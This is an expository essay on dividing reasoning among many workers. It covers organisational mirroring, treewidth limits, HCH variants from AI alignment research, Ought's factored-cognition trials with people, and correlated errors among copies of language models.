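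Dependences can also change while the communication stays the same. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, compared the connections between parts of an aircraft engine with the communication between the teams designing them. They argue that established patterns of communication contain a company's knowledge of how its product fits together, which helps the company develop similar products but makes it harder to adopt a new design. Colfer and Baldwin describe a study by Brusoni and Prencipe in which engineers relied on ties formed around an earlier design, and the resulting flaws grounded two aircraft fleets.

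*The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* (2010) compared parts of vehicles at a large car company, using warranty repairs to measure quality. Repairs were most common for parts that were moderately central in the network of dependencies. One possible reason is that engineers already pay close attention to the most connected parts.

Companies can protect themselves by knowing more than their own task requires, which is what Colfer and Baldwin mean by partial mirroring in most of the successful cases. For instance, a manufacturer that buys its engines may keep engineers who understand engine design and can spot a conflict with the rest of the product. Similarly, a superintendent who delegates questions would need to know enough about the presses to notice when an answer about them affects the shifts.

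Some organisations also did well without mirroring. In nine of the 13 cases, separate companies worked closely on a shared problem, relying on trust and the prospect of future business. The others included Black & Decker and Sony, where close-knit teams deliberately designed products with separable parts.

Open collaborative projects, most of which produce software, are the largest exception. Ten of 18 studies of such projects found no match between ties and dependences. Some found short-lived groups working on closely connected code in brief bursts, and others found core developers contributing to many parts of a program. Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to digital tools that allow new forms of coordination. A programmer can read a colleague's latest change and test whether it breaks anything, without exchanging a message. Researchers who count only messages would then miss much of the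 coordination, so these projects may have more ties than their communication records suggest.

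## Theory of tree-shaped and connected decompositions

Ford ran into difficulty when it divided its work as if the parts were independent and later found that they were not. A tree-shaped decomposition carries the same risk, because siblings have no contact and may not know that their questions are related. How much this hurts performance depends mainly on how interdependent the sub-questions are, and for some kinds of question there is an exact theory of the loss.

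### The tree as a network

A tree with three levels below the root, in which every worker above the bottom level asks ten others, has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 workers and 1,110 ties. Its average path length is about 5.6, compared with 278 for a circle of the same size, so it is efficient by the usual definition. Whether it is centralised depends on the index. No worker has more than 11 ties, so Freeman's index based on ties is below 0.01. But the root lies on the shortest route between 90% of all pairs of other workers, and the index based on control is about 0.90.

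Most results about networked search do not apply to this tree. In Lazer and Friedman's model, in Wildcat Wells and in the data-science competitions, everyone works on the same problem and has a complete solution that others can copy. Siblings in a tree usually answer different questions. A worker calculating the cost of overtime can't replace that answer with a sibling's figure for press hours. The danger that everyone will copy the same mediocre solution is therefore no reason to keep these siblings from communicating.

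Overload of the centre carries over to the tree, since every parent has to read ten answers, notice what is missing and fit the rest together. The tree spreads this work far better than a wheel of 1,111 people, whose hub would have to read 1,110 reports. But it does so by leaving information out. If each worker may write one page, the bottom level produces a thousand pages and the root reads ten.

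Independent exploration also helps in a tree when a parent gives several workers the same question and can recognise the best answer, as when the superintendent compares 16 separate schedules. If the parent gives each worker a different question, the workers are just as independent, but the parent gets only one attempt at each question.

The closest match among the earlier models is Rivkin and Siggelkow's model of a company in which each department decides its own part of the solution. Dividing the choices barely reduced the company's performance when no department's choices depended on another's, but few real problems can be divided that way.

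### Nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, but only thin partitions separate the cubicles within a room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run and affects the others in the long run only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

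A tree of sub-questions should work well under similar conditions, where each worker can settle the details alone and a short summary contains everything the other workers need. Because the parts still affect each other a little, the parent may have to ask a second round of questions that include the other workers' summaries.

The analogy has a limit. Two rooms interact weakly if little heat flows between them, but in a design problem a single shared dimension can determine whether two parts fit together. Two sub-questions may therefore need close coordination even if they are connected in only one respect.

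Workers also need a way to tell whether their own part is right. Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would have to test about half of the 100^10 possibilities on average, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 10 × 50 = 500 trials. Ten workers with one dial each could then open the safe in the time it takes to test one dial. If the dials do not click, no worker can recognise the right setting until the other nine dials are also right, so giving each worker a separate dial does not help.

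Very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but Simon thought that such systems were far from rare in nature and society. Even there, some parts have strong links to almost all the others. In an economy, for example, most prices depend mainly on a few others, but consumption affects most industries. Similarly, a budget that every department draws on makes it harder for a superintendent to divide up the planning of a factory.

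### The price of shared choices

Suppose the superintendent asks one worker for the most profitable production plan and another for the cheapest maintenance plan. Both plans depend on whether each of four machines runs in the morning, in the afternoon or at night. There are 3^4 = 81 possible timetables, and the superintendent does not know which is best.

The superintendent can always find the best combination by asking each worker for 81 conditional answers, one for each timetable. One worker gives the highest profit under each timetable, and the other gives the lowest maintenance cost. The superintendent then subtracts the costs from the profits and chooses the timetable with the largest difference. In general, if two sub-questions share k variables with d possible values each, a parent who does not know the values may need d^k conditional answers from each worker. With ten machines, that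 would be 59,049 answers.

If the superintendent fixes the timetable in advance, each worker has to give only one answer. But the superintendent is guessing at the timetable, and if the guess is wrong, two excellent answers won't show that another timetable would have been better.

The siblings could also talk to each other. If the maintenance worker knows that the second machine can't run at night, one message to the production worker rules out 27 of the 81 timetables. Talking saves work when the siblings have such knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee a good plan. Siblings who only take turns improving their own parts can settle on a poor combination, or keep undoing each other's changes, like the production and maintenance managers whose plant never settled.

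A parent in a tree can pass on the same fact by including it in the next question. This takes one more step than direct contact and works only if the maintenance worker thinks to mention the restriction and the parent sees that it matters to production. Siblings who can talk can discover together what they need to tell each other, which a parent has to work out from two separate reports.

The figure of 81 is an upper limit. If each machine's running time adds a separate amount to profit and to maintenance cost, each worker needs to supply only 12 numbers, one for each machine and time of day. But the number of answers can also multiply further down the tree. If the production worker divides the question between two helpers who share four more three-way choices, and both sets of choices affect both helpers, each may have to give 81 × 81 = 6,561 answers.

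### Treewidth

Computer scientists measure how well a whole problem divides by its treewidth. To find it, draw a point for each choice and join two points whenever a constraint involves both choices. Then put the choices into overlapping groups, known as bags, and connect the bags in a tree that meets two conditions:

1. Every choice is in at least one bag, and every two choices with a line between them are together in at least one bag.
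2. All the bags that contain a given choice form a connected part of the tree.

The width of this arrangement is one less than the number of choices in its largest bag. The treewidth is the smallest width of any possible arrangement. Each bag can serve as a sub-question, and the overlap between two bags contains the choices that their workers share.

A chain of choices, in which each choice constrains only the next, has a treewidth of 1 because the bags can be successive pairs. A square grid, in which each choice constrains its immediate neighbours, has a treewidth equal to its side length. If each choice has three options, a parent who splits a chain in the middle has one shared choice and needs three conditional answers from each half, while a parent who splits a ten-by-ten grid along a column has ten shared choices and may need 59,049 answers from each half.

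*The tractability of CSP classes defined by forbidden patterns* (2011) gives the total work for problems whose constraints each involve two choices. With n choices, d options per choice and treewidth at most w, the work grows in proportion to n × d^(w+1). The table shows the value of this expression for d = 3.

| Arrangement | Choices | Treewidth | n × 3^(w+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 | 1 | 900 |
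| Chain | 400 | 1 | 3,600 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 10 | 17.7 million |
| 20 × 20 grid | 400 | 20 | 4.2 trillion |

Each choice has at most four neighbours in the grid and two in the chain, so the number of dependences per choice does not explain the difference. Cutting any one link splits the chain in two, but dividing the grid into two large pieces requires cutting many links.

Running time that grows exponentially with treewidth is probably unavoidable in general. *Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth are Probably Optimal* (Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh, 2010) examines several problems, including colouring a network so that neighbours always differ. It proves that with three or more colours, no method can bring the base of the exponential below the number of colours, assuming a standard hypothesis about the difficulty of logic problems. *New Limits of Treewidth-based tractability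 in Optimization* (2018) describes a broader result by Grohe. Under another common assumption, a family of constraint problems can be solved in polynomial time, whatever the constraints, only if its treewidth stays below some fixed limit.

These limits apply to every method, even when all the workers talk freely, because treewidth is a property of the problem and adding ties between siblings does not change it. A tree of workers can also carry out the standard method, with each worker filling in a table of conditional answers for its parent. So on well-defined problems, isolated siblings need not do much worse than connected ones if somebody has already mapped the dependencies.

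That condition is hard to meet. Finding the best set of bags is itself an NP-complete problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested tree decompositions with language models in *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks*, and note that ambiguity and missing context often make it impossible to write a practical problem out fully as constraints. However, the limits concern the hardest constraints that could occur. Real constraints are often milder, and people who understand them can take shortcuts. Direct contact between siblings is most likely to help in these cases, where nobody has a complete map but each worker knows something useful about the others' parts.

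### Variants of HCH

In HCH, which Paul Christiano (2018) defined in *Humans Consulting HCH*, every worker is a copy of one person. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* distinguishes weak HCH from strong HCH. Weak HCH is a plain tree in which every sub-question goes to a fresh copy.

Even weak HCH can do more than hand out separate pieces of work. Zhu points out that a worker who has made partial progress can write it down and ask another copy to continue, so the ties carry unfinished work as well as questions and answers. A long series of copies could imitate one person thinking for years, and many such series could imitate a team, or a company made up of teams.

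In strong HCH, workers can communicate directly and use a shared external memory. A parent can return to a worker who remembers the earlier conversation. Conditional questions therefore take less work, because the superintendent can ask about one timetable, study the reply and choose the next without explaining the factory again.

Messages in strong HCH can also contain pointers. A pointer is a short label for something stored elsewhere, such as a long document the reader can open or another worker the reader can question. If the superintendent sends the maintenance worker a pointer to the production worker, the two siblings can talk. Strong HCH therefore starts as a tree, but its workers can add ties where they see a need.

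Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, analyzed what pointers add in theory in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* and a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. The proofs assume that the person can solve any problem solvable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length) and that the machine the person consults has learned its task perfectly. Under these assumptions, weak HCH can solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. HCH with pointers can solve every problem that a computer can solve at all, because workers can handle material of any size by looking at a small part at a time.

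In the proof for weak HCH, the workers simulate a computer one step at a time. To find out what the computer is doing at step 1,000,000,000, a worker asks what it was doing one step earlier and what was in the nearby memory cells. The step number has only ten digits, so the question stays short, and no worker has to read the whole memory.

The same construction shows why stored answers are valuable. Each question about the computer's state leads to three questions about the previous step, so following the computer for 30 steps in a plain tree takes more than a billion consultations. Fewer than 1,000 of these questions are distinct, so workers who could look up earlier answers would avoid nearly all of the work. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of a tree of mathematicians, which might prove the same lemma thousands of times because workers in separate branches each need it.

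A store of answers also acts as a hidden centre connecting the branches. If a worker saves a faulty proof of the lemma, the mistake spreads to every branch that uses it, whereas workers who had to prove the lemma again might have noticed the mistake.

Commenters on Hubinger's first post disagreed about the practical value of the proofs. One objected that no physical machine could learn to answer perfectly at this level, so arguments that assume perfect answers would not apply to any real system. Another thought such results were still a useful guide, but doubted that people resemble polynomial-time algorithms, because a person can solve a tiny case of a very hard type of logic problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers. The proofs establish that short messages and isolated siblings are no barrier in principle, but they contain no estimate of what fallible workers could achieve with a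 realistic number of consultations.

### When one worker does everything

Rafael Harth, a writer on AI alignment, argued that repeated consultation could make decomposition pointless in a training scheme for approximating HCH. Developers train a model to imitate a person, then let the person answer harder questions with the help of copies of that model, and train a new model to imitate the person and helpers together. They repeat this many times. The person is supposed to divide each question among the copies, so that every increase in ability comes from a division that a human made.

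After enough rounds, the model may be more capable than the person. If the person can return to the same copy any number of times, an easy strategy is to give one copy the whole question and keep asking it to continue. The network then has only two workers, and the person no longer contributes much. Harth concluded that the scheme would amount to one model overseeing the training of the next, with the advantage of more time to think.

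Harth thought that this might still work but would need a different safety argument, because people could no longer point to a series of small questions into which a human had divided the work. Telling the person not to rely on one copy, or strictly limiting how long any copy may work, would preserve the decomposition. Under either rule, some of the ability that repeated consultation was meant to add would be lost.

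### Whether most problems can be divided

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that dividing problems among many workers fails as a general method. Wentworth deliberately presented only one side of the case, to make the underlying intuitions explicit. The argument starts with companies, where people divide intellectual work badly even when most of them are trying to help. HCH workers imitate people, so Wentworth expected them to have the same trouble. Wentworth also cited unsuccessful trials that Ought, a research organisation, ran with people.

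In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner who knows what the business needs works with a lawyer who knows contract law. They usually produce a worse contract than an owner who was also a legal expert would write. The d^k calculation assumes that somebody can list the shared variables, but here the owner may not mention a fact because only a lawyer would see its importance, and the lawyer doesn't know to ask.

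A commenter with experience of engineering teams described the same difficulty. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, or to realise that the team had misunderstood the customer's requirements. Ten people could design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped heavily. The commenter expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth as long on it.

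Others replied that large organisations clearly achieve things that individuals cannot. Wentworth agreed that some problems divide well, citing assembly lines. But a group of 100 can succeed because one member does the hard thinking, whereas factorisation is supposed to work without anyone doing a large share. Using it to align AI would also require every essential sub-problem to be divisible, so a single exception could defeat the plan. This objection is reasonable for a method that has to work on every sub-problem, but weaker against using trees for selected questions whose dependences people understand.

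Wentworth's other argument concerns how messages move up the tree. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores the question and instead replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives a persuasive argument. A parent who finds it convincing passes it on. In a very large tree, many such messages compete, and the ones that reach the root are those that persuade people, whether or not they are true. This can happen without any intent to harm, because a worker who leaves out contrary evidence through ordinary bias also makes a message more likely to be passed on.

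Whether such a message reaches the root depends on how often parents pass it on, as a rough calculation shows. A tree with ten levels and ten sub-questions per worker has a billion workers at the bottom. If one in a million of them writes such a message, there are 1,000 messages, and each has to get past eight parents before it reaches the root. If parents pass on half of those they read, about four arrive (1,000 × 0.5^8). If they pass on a tenth, the expected number is 0.00001. Each extra level multiplies the number of messages written by ten but also adds a parent who must pass them on, so a deeper tree makes the problem worse whenever parents pass on more than one in ten.

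The calculation treats the parents' decisions as independent, but copies of one person would probably react alike. A message that persuades one of them could therefore persuade them all. A true and important discovery has to travel up the same route, and parents who reject everything surprising would lose it. They need some way to tell the two kinds of message apart.

A commenter suggested placing the workers in a science laboratory, where they could test many of the sub-questions, and argued that HCH is vulnerable to persuasive errors mainly because it lacks such checks. Wentworth said that access to experiments would be a reason for much more optimism, but added that people tend to avoid tests that might refute their own answers. Parents in the tree could reduce that problem by choosing the tests themselves. Wei Dai replied with a different argument, that much of the trouble in companies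 comes from conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have.

Christiano was much more hopeful about very large trees. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions of the next level. Christiano guessed that such a tree could start with no knowledge of calculus and get close to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers, but added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

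The tree in this example has about 1.1 billion workers, so it contains about three million years of work, though no individual works for more than a day. Christiano's guess therefore depends on whether people can build on results they do not have time to understand fully. Zhu thought weak HCH would struggle to accumulate knowledge this way. Strong HCH might manage it by keeping the knowledge in shared memory while individuals carried out small steps, like ants in a colony, but Zhu was unsure how this would work in detail.

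## Trials of divided reasoning with people

The disagreement between Christiano and Wentworth is about trees far too large for anyone to build with people. Small trees are possible, and Ought ran several trials of what it calls factored cognition between 2018 and 2020. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines the question as whether difficult problems can be solved through many small contributions from workers who do not know the big picture.

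### Ten minutes each

In relay programming, programmers work on a problem in a chain. Each works for ten minutes and then leaves, and the next starts from the notes and code that earlier players left behind. Buck Shlegeris proposed it as a game, and Ben Goldhaber ran it for Ought in late 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Players shared a document for the mathematics and an editor for the code, and the website checked their answers.

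Ought counted 98 people who had signed up and 281 turns on 40 problems, or about 47 hours of work. Participants had solved four problems by then. By the end, there were 103 volunteers and 48 hours of work, but no more problems had been solved.

This apparent failure is hard to interpret because the average problem received only seven turns, or 70 minutes. The organisers thought one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. The average chain therefore had about as much time as one person would have needed, and its members had to spend part of it reading each other's notes. Nobody gave the same problems to people working alone for comparison. The players' skill also varied widely, and some could not have solved these problems under any arrangement.

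The longest chain had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. One wrong line of code survived to the end because no player could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. On another problem, the players' answer was off by only about a hundred-millionth. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read the problem and what others had tried. This player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

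Some players learned to prepare the next person's turn instead of continuing to work on the problem themselves. They restated the puzzle in simpler terms, wrote tests for parts of the program and marked which tasks were ready to start. On one of the solved problems, players quickly built on each other's work. But a participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless and that one person, usually the same one, eventually ignored them and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Where that happened, the chain succeeded because having more players raised the chance of including someone who could solve the problem alone, as in Lorge and Solomon's formula.

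Goldhaber did not think the trial showed much about divided reasoning, because the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software. The practical lessons were that players need a way to hide details from the next person, and that they should decide what a task must return before anyone starts it.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was more hopeful than Wentworth about dividing problems, also expected relays to struggle. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that one hard puzzle would take a relay more than 50 times as long as one person working alone, though a 45-minute puzzle seemed much more feasible. Since people on both sides expected poor results, such results give little reason to favour either side.

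### A tree of short questions

Ought built Mosaic, a web application that organises work as a tree. Each worker opens a workspace containing one question and either answers it or writes sub-questions for others. Longer material is hidden behind pointers, as in strong HCH, and the worker chooses which ones to open. At first, Ought tried Mosaic only informally with single users, so it could not tell how much harder the work becomes when each question goes to someone new.

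In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

Questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took groups at least one to two hours when they divided the work, so they finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. The 90-second limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much each worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters. This still forces people to divide the work but gives them time to think.

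To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, to answer the sub-questions that seemed least in doubt so that a group could concentrate on the difficult ones. A correct answer to the top-level question would therefore depend partly on people with full information and on Ought's judgement about which sub-questions were easy.

One person can read all of a short passage, so dividing it among a tree of workers can save little time. Such a trial can still test whether isolated workers reach the right answer at all, in preparation for texts that no single person could read. Ought concluded that divided reasoning seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not yet reached its central difficulty.

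### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having people judge answers in pieces. Experts with full access to a text proposed the answers, and the judges had very little access to it.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. If experts or trained models can already answer a question well, there is no need to rebuild that ability from small steps. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. And answering interesting questions took enormous trees. Ought could shrink them by letting oracles answer whole branches and letting an opponent choose which branch to examine, but that was already close to judging an expert's answer.

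The last reason concerned training AI. A worked example shows a model what to do, but not how much worse it is to do something else. A judgement between two answers shows which is better.

In the new game, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters in total. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask up to six further questions, which both experts answered. A different judge then had to decide in the same way which of those answers was honest, and this continued until a judge could choose without asking more questions. The experts could mislead but could not invent quotations.

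These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, without producing an answer to the top question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. Good strategies had not emerged from play as it had hoped, and many that players tried were too specific to the game's rules and to album reviews. Its staff decided to design strategies themselves and test them on single-layer trees.

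### Arguments about film reviews

Ought (2020) then ran a simpler experiment with 51 film reviews. An expert read each review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then used subclaims and quotations to argue for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step.

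The judges had not read the review. Some saw only the main claim, and others saw it with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal. In the two-level version, a judge saw either the main claim with its subclaims and a rebuttal, or one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. Each judge rated how likely the claim or subclaim was to be true, based on what they saw. At least four people rated each step, and under the formula used, the main claim passed only if every step did.

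This network is a tree in which the workers only evaluate. People who had read everything decided how to divide the argument, and no worker combined the replies.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

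The judges who saw evidence did somewhat better than the 51% accuracy of rejecting every claim. However, Ought chose the formula's settings after seeing the data, separately for each version, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. This can make the results look better than they are. The judges in the first column had no evidence, and their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims, yet the chosen setting accepted no false claims. With three other settings, accuracy in the two-level version ranged from 55% to 67%. The experiment also does not show that subclaims helped, because the last two columns differ by only one accepted true claim and one accepted false claim.

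The best setting for two levels took roughly the lowest rating any judge gave a step, and rejected the step if that rating was below 23%. A typical argument received about 32 ratings, so a single sceptical judge could cause it to be rejected. This setting rejected almost all the false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

In Steiner's terms, the task is conjunctive, since every step has to pass. The two-level arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If steps pass independently, accepting 42% of true claims corresponds to passing each sound step about 81% of the time. Ought hoped to reach five levels. If each claim were still split into the same number of subclaims, a five-level argument would have about 150 steps, and each would have to pass 99.5% of the time for even half of the true claims to be accepted. Larger trees can therefore help only if their steps are much easier to judge or the formula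 allows for some errors.

To find out what had gone wrong, Ought examined a less strict setting, which accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges had missed that part of the claim was unsupported. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The rebutting expert could not point out the gap, because rebuttals could contain only quotations from the review.

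In another case, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", meaning that they were immature adults. A reader of the whole review could tell, for instance because one of them was a college graduate, but no short quotation was enough to correct the impression that they were in high school.

Some true claims were rejected for a similar reason. One review made its approval clear through a long account of the small humiliations that drive the main character to snap, but no single sentence praised the work. Isolation was not the only cause of the 12 wrong rejections. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments, and who had read everything, contributed substantially to eight of them.

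The experiment had no comparison group of ordinary judges who saw a whole argument at once, so its results can't separate errors caused by isolation from errors caused by the difficulty of the claims. The claims were also unusually convenient, because Ought's staff wrote them and chose ones that suited two-level arguments.

### Small pieces with fixed boundaries

One trial of divided work outside Ought did have a comparison group. In microtask programming, a developer receives a short description of a function and some unfinished code, and adds and tests one more behaviour. In *Large-Scale Microtask Programming*, Aghayi (2020) reports an experiment in which 28 developers did either microtasks or ordinary programming tasks. Those given microtasks started and finished sooner. They were also more productive individually and wrote better code, which Aghayi had not expected.

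In an earlier trial without a comparison group, nine developers completed 350 microtasks, with a median time of under five minutes per task. They built most of a small to-do service and implemented 27 of its 34 behaviours correctly.

A five-minute microtask is half as long as a relay turn, so short turns alone cannot explain why the relays failed. For the microtask developers, a client specified in advance what the service should do, and software created and assigned the pieces. Relay players had to work out what the pieces were. Aghayi notes that even microtask developers can make conflicting assumptions.

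The Knowledge Accelerator, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, also relies on software for the overall view. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) describes how non-experts researched and wrote coherent reports while a program sorted and organised the material, although none of them saw the whole. Both cases support dividing work when someone or something keeps track of how the parts fit. They are weaker evidence for HCH, where the isolated workers must also keep track of the parts themselves.

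### Too little context or too small a tree

Wentworth cited the relay trial, but the film experiment is more specific evidence that isolation loses too much context. Several errors in the film experiment can be traced to information that was spread across a review and did not fit into any short message. Adding workers would not recover such information unless somebody knew to ask for it.

The opposite view is that these trials were too small to test the idea. The film arguments had at most two levels, and the relays had little more time than one person would need. The workers were also beginners. Relay players averaged fewer than three turns each, and Ought found that people needed several attempts to get a sense of how to help the next player. Burgess's groups, by comparison, needed hundreds of problems before the effect of their network faded. Shah expected copies of one person to do much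 better once they had time to develop a shared way of working.

The two views imply different results for practised workers in deeper trees, but Ought never ran that experiment. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive and asked why no further ones had appeared. Ought's staff gave a partial answer in Ought's 2022 *AMA*, saying that when an experiment failed, they had found it hard to tell whether they had chosen a poor task or whether dividing the work did not solve the problem. The failures in the film experiment are good evidence that short extracts can lose tone and scattered clues, but they do not show how often this would happen in problems with clearer boundaries.

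By then Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant in which language models do the small steps. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, for example, such a system could check separately whether the participants and the researchers knew who had received the placebo, and then answer narrower questions from single paragraphs of the paper.

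## How far copies of one model count as separate workers

In a system like Elicit, every worker may be a copy of the same language model. A developer can run as many copies as the budget allows and give each its own instructions and text. Most of the experiments so far used different people as workers, and the results depend on facts about people that may not hold for copies.

| What the findings rely on | An example from the earlier research |
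|---|---|
| Workers make different errors | Lorge and Solomon's formula, which gives a group of four people four separate chances |
| Workers use different methods | Groups that beat their best member on letters-to-numbers problems |
| Workers have limited attention | The overloaded hub of a wheel |
| Workers have private interests | Departments that improve their own results at the company's expense |
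| Workers remember earlier problems | Burgess's groups, whose network stopped mattering after hundreds of puzzles |

### The effective number of workers

Suppose n workers estimate the same quantity and a manager averages their answers. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two workers, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If each estimate has variance σ², the variance of the average is (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Independent workers would give σ²/n, so the n correlated workers are only as good as

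n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 16 copies with ρ = 0.5, this is 16/8.5, or about 1.9. However many copies the manager adds, the number never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 2.

The formula comes from survey research, where people in one household tend to give similar answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, applied it to logs in which two Llama 3 models answered mathematics questions 10,000 times each. The correlation between two attempts at the same question ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, so for estimating a model's average score, 10,000 attempts at one question gave about as much information as two independent observations. Nearly all of this correlation came from differences in difficulty between questions, since a question that is hard for one copy is hard for all of them. When Bay and Yearick compared separate sessions of a smaller model, they found almost no further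 dependence between attempts after accounting for how often the model solved each question.

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for search, where one success can be enough. Imagine two models that are each right 30% of the time, with ρ = 0.5. The first can solve only 46% of the questions, and it gets those right in 65% of its attempts. The second always solves 18% of the questions and gets the rest right in 15% of its attempts. With 16 copies, the effective number of workers is 1.9 for both models, but the chance that at least one copy finds the answer is about 46% for the first model and 94% for the second.

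A right answer from one copy helps only if it can be recognised. Bay and Yearick also analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. Copies can therefore be useful for finding answers when a program can check them, but they are much less useful when they have to choose an answer by voting. Laughlin makes the same distinction for people with his idea of demonstrability.

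### Shared mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models to see whether using different models leads to different errors. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
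|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared a basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed, which suggests that better models will not automatically be more independent. But random choice is a weak baseline for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. For example, most people who get the bat-and-ball question wrong give the same answer, 10 cents.

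In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points, but identifying that member required knowing the correct answers.

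Kohli estimated that ten human judges were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. People therefore share mistakes too, but apparently fewer than the models do. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the "correct" label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. If all the models shared a defensible reading that most annotators rejected, it counted as a shared error.

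Giving copies of one model different roles is cheaper than using several models. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat act as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and judge whether the evidence supplied with a claim supported it. Across six sets of claims, the correlation between errors was 0.52 for the skeptic and the advocate, 0.65 for the skeptic and the expert, and 0.86 for the advocate and the expert. Using the average of these correlations in the formula, the three personas are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges.

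The pooled figures combine widely varying results. The skeptic and the advocate had a correlation of 0.98 on one set of claims but only 0.29 on another, so a role can sometimes make a difference. All three personas read the same evidence, so some of the correlation may come from that rather than the shared model. When Ji rewrote the personas' instructions in seven ways, the original panel and every rewritten version still failed on the same 49 of 120 test claims.

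### Different methods

The best-known argument for mixing methods comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, each solver has a fixed way of improving solutions. Members of a team take turns, each starting from where the last one stopped, until nobody can find an improvement. Their theorem needs several conditions:

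1. No solver ever makes a solution worse.
2. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
3. For every solution short of the best, some solver in the population can improve it.
4. The pool of candidates is very large, and the team is large enough too.

Under these conditions, a team picked at random from the pool almost certainly outperforms a team of the same size containing the pool's best individual performers. As the pool grows, the best performers become more alike, so they get stuck in the same places, while the random team includes someone who can make further progress.

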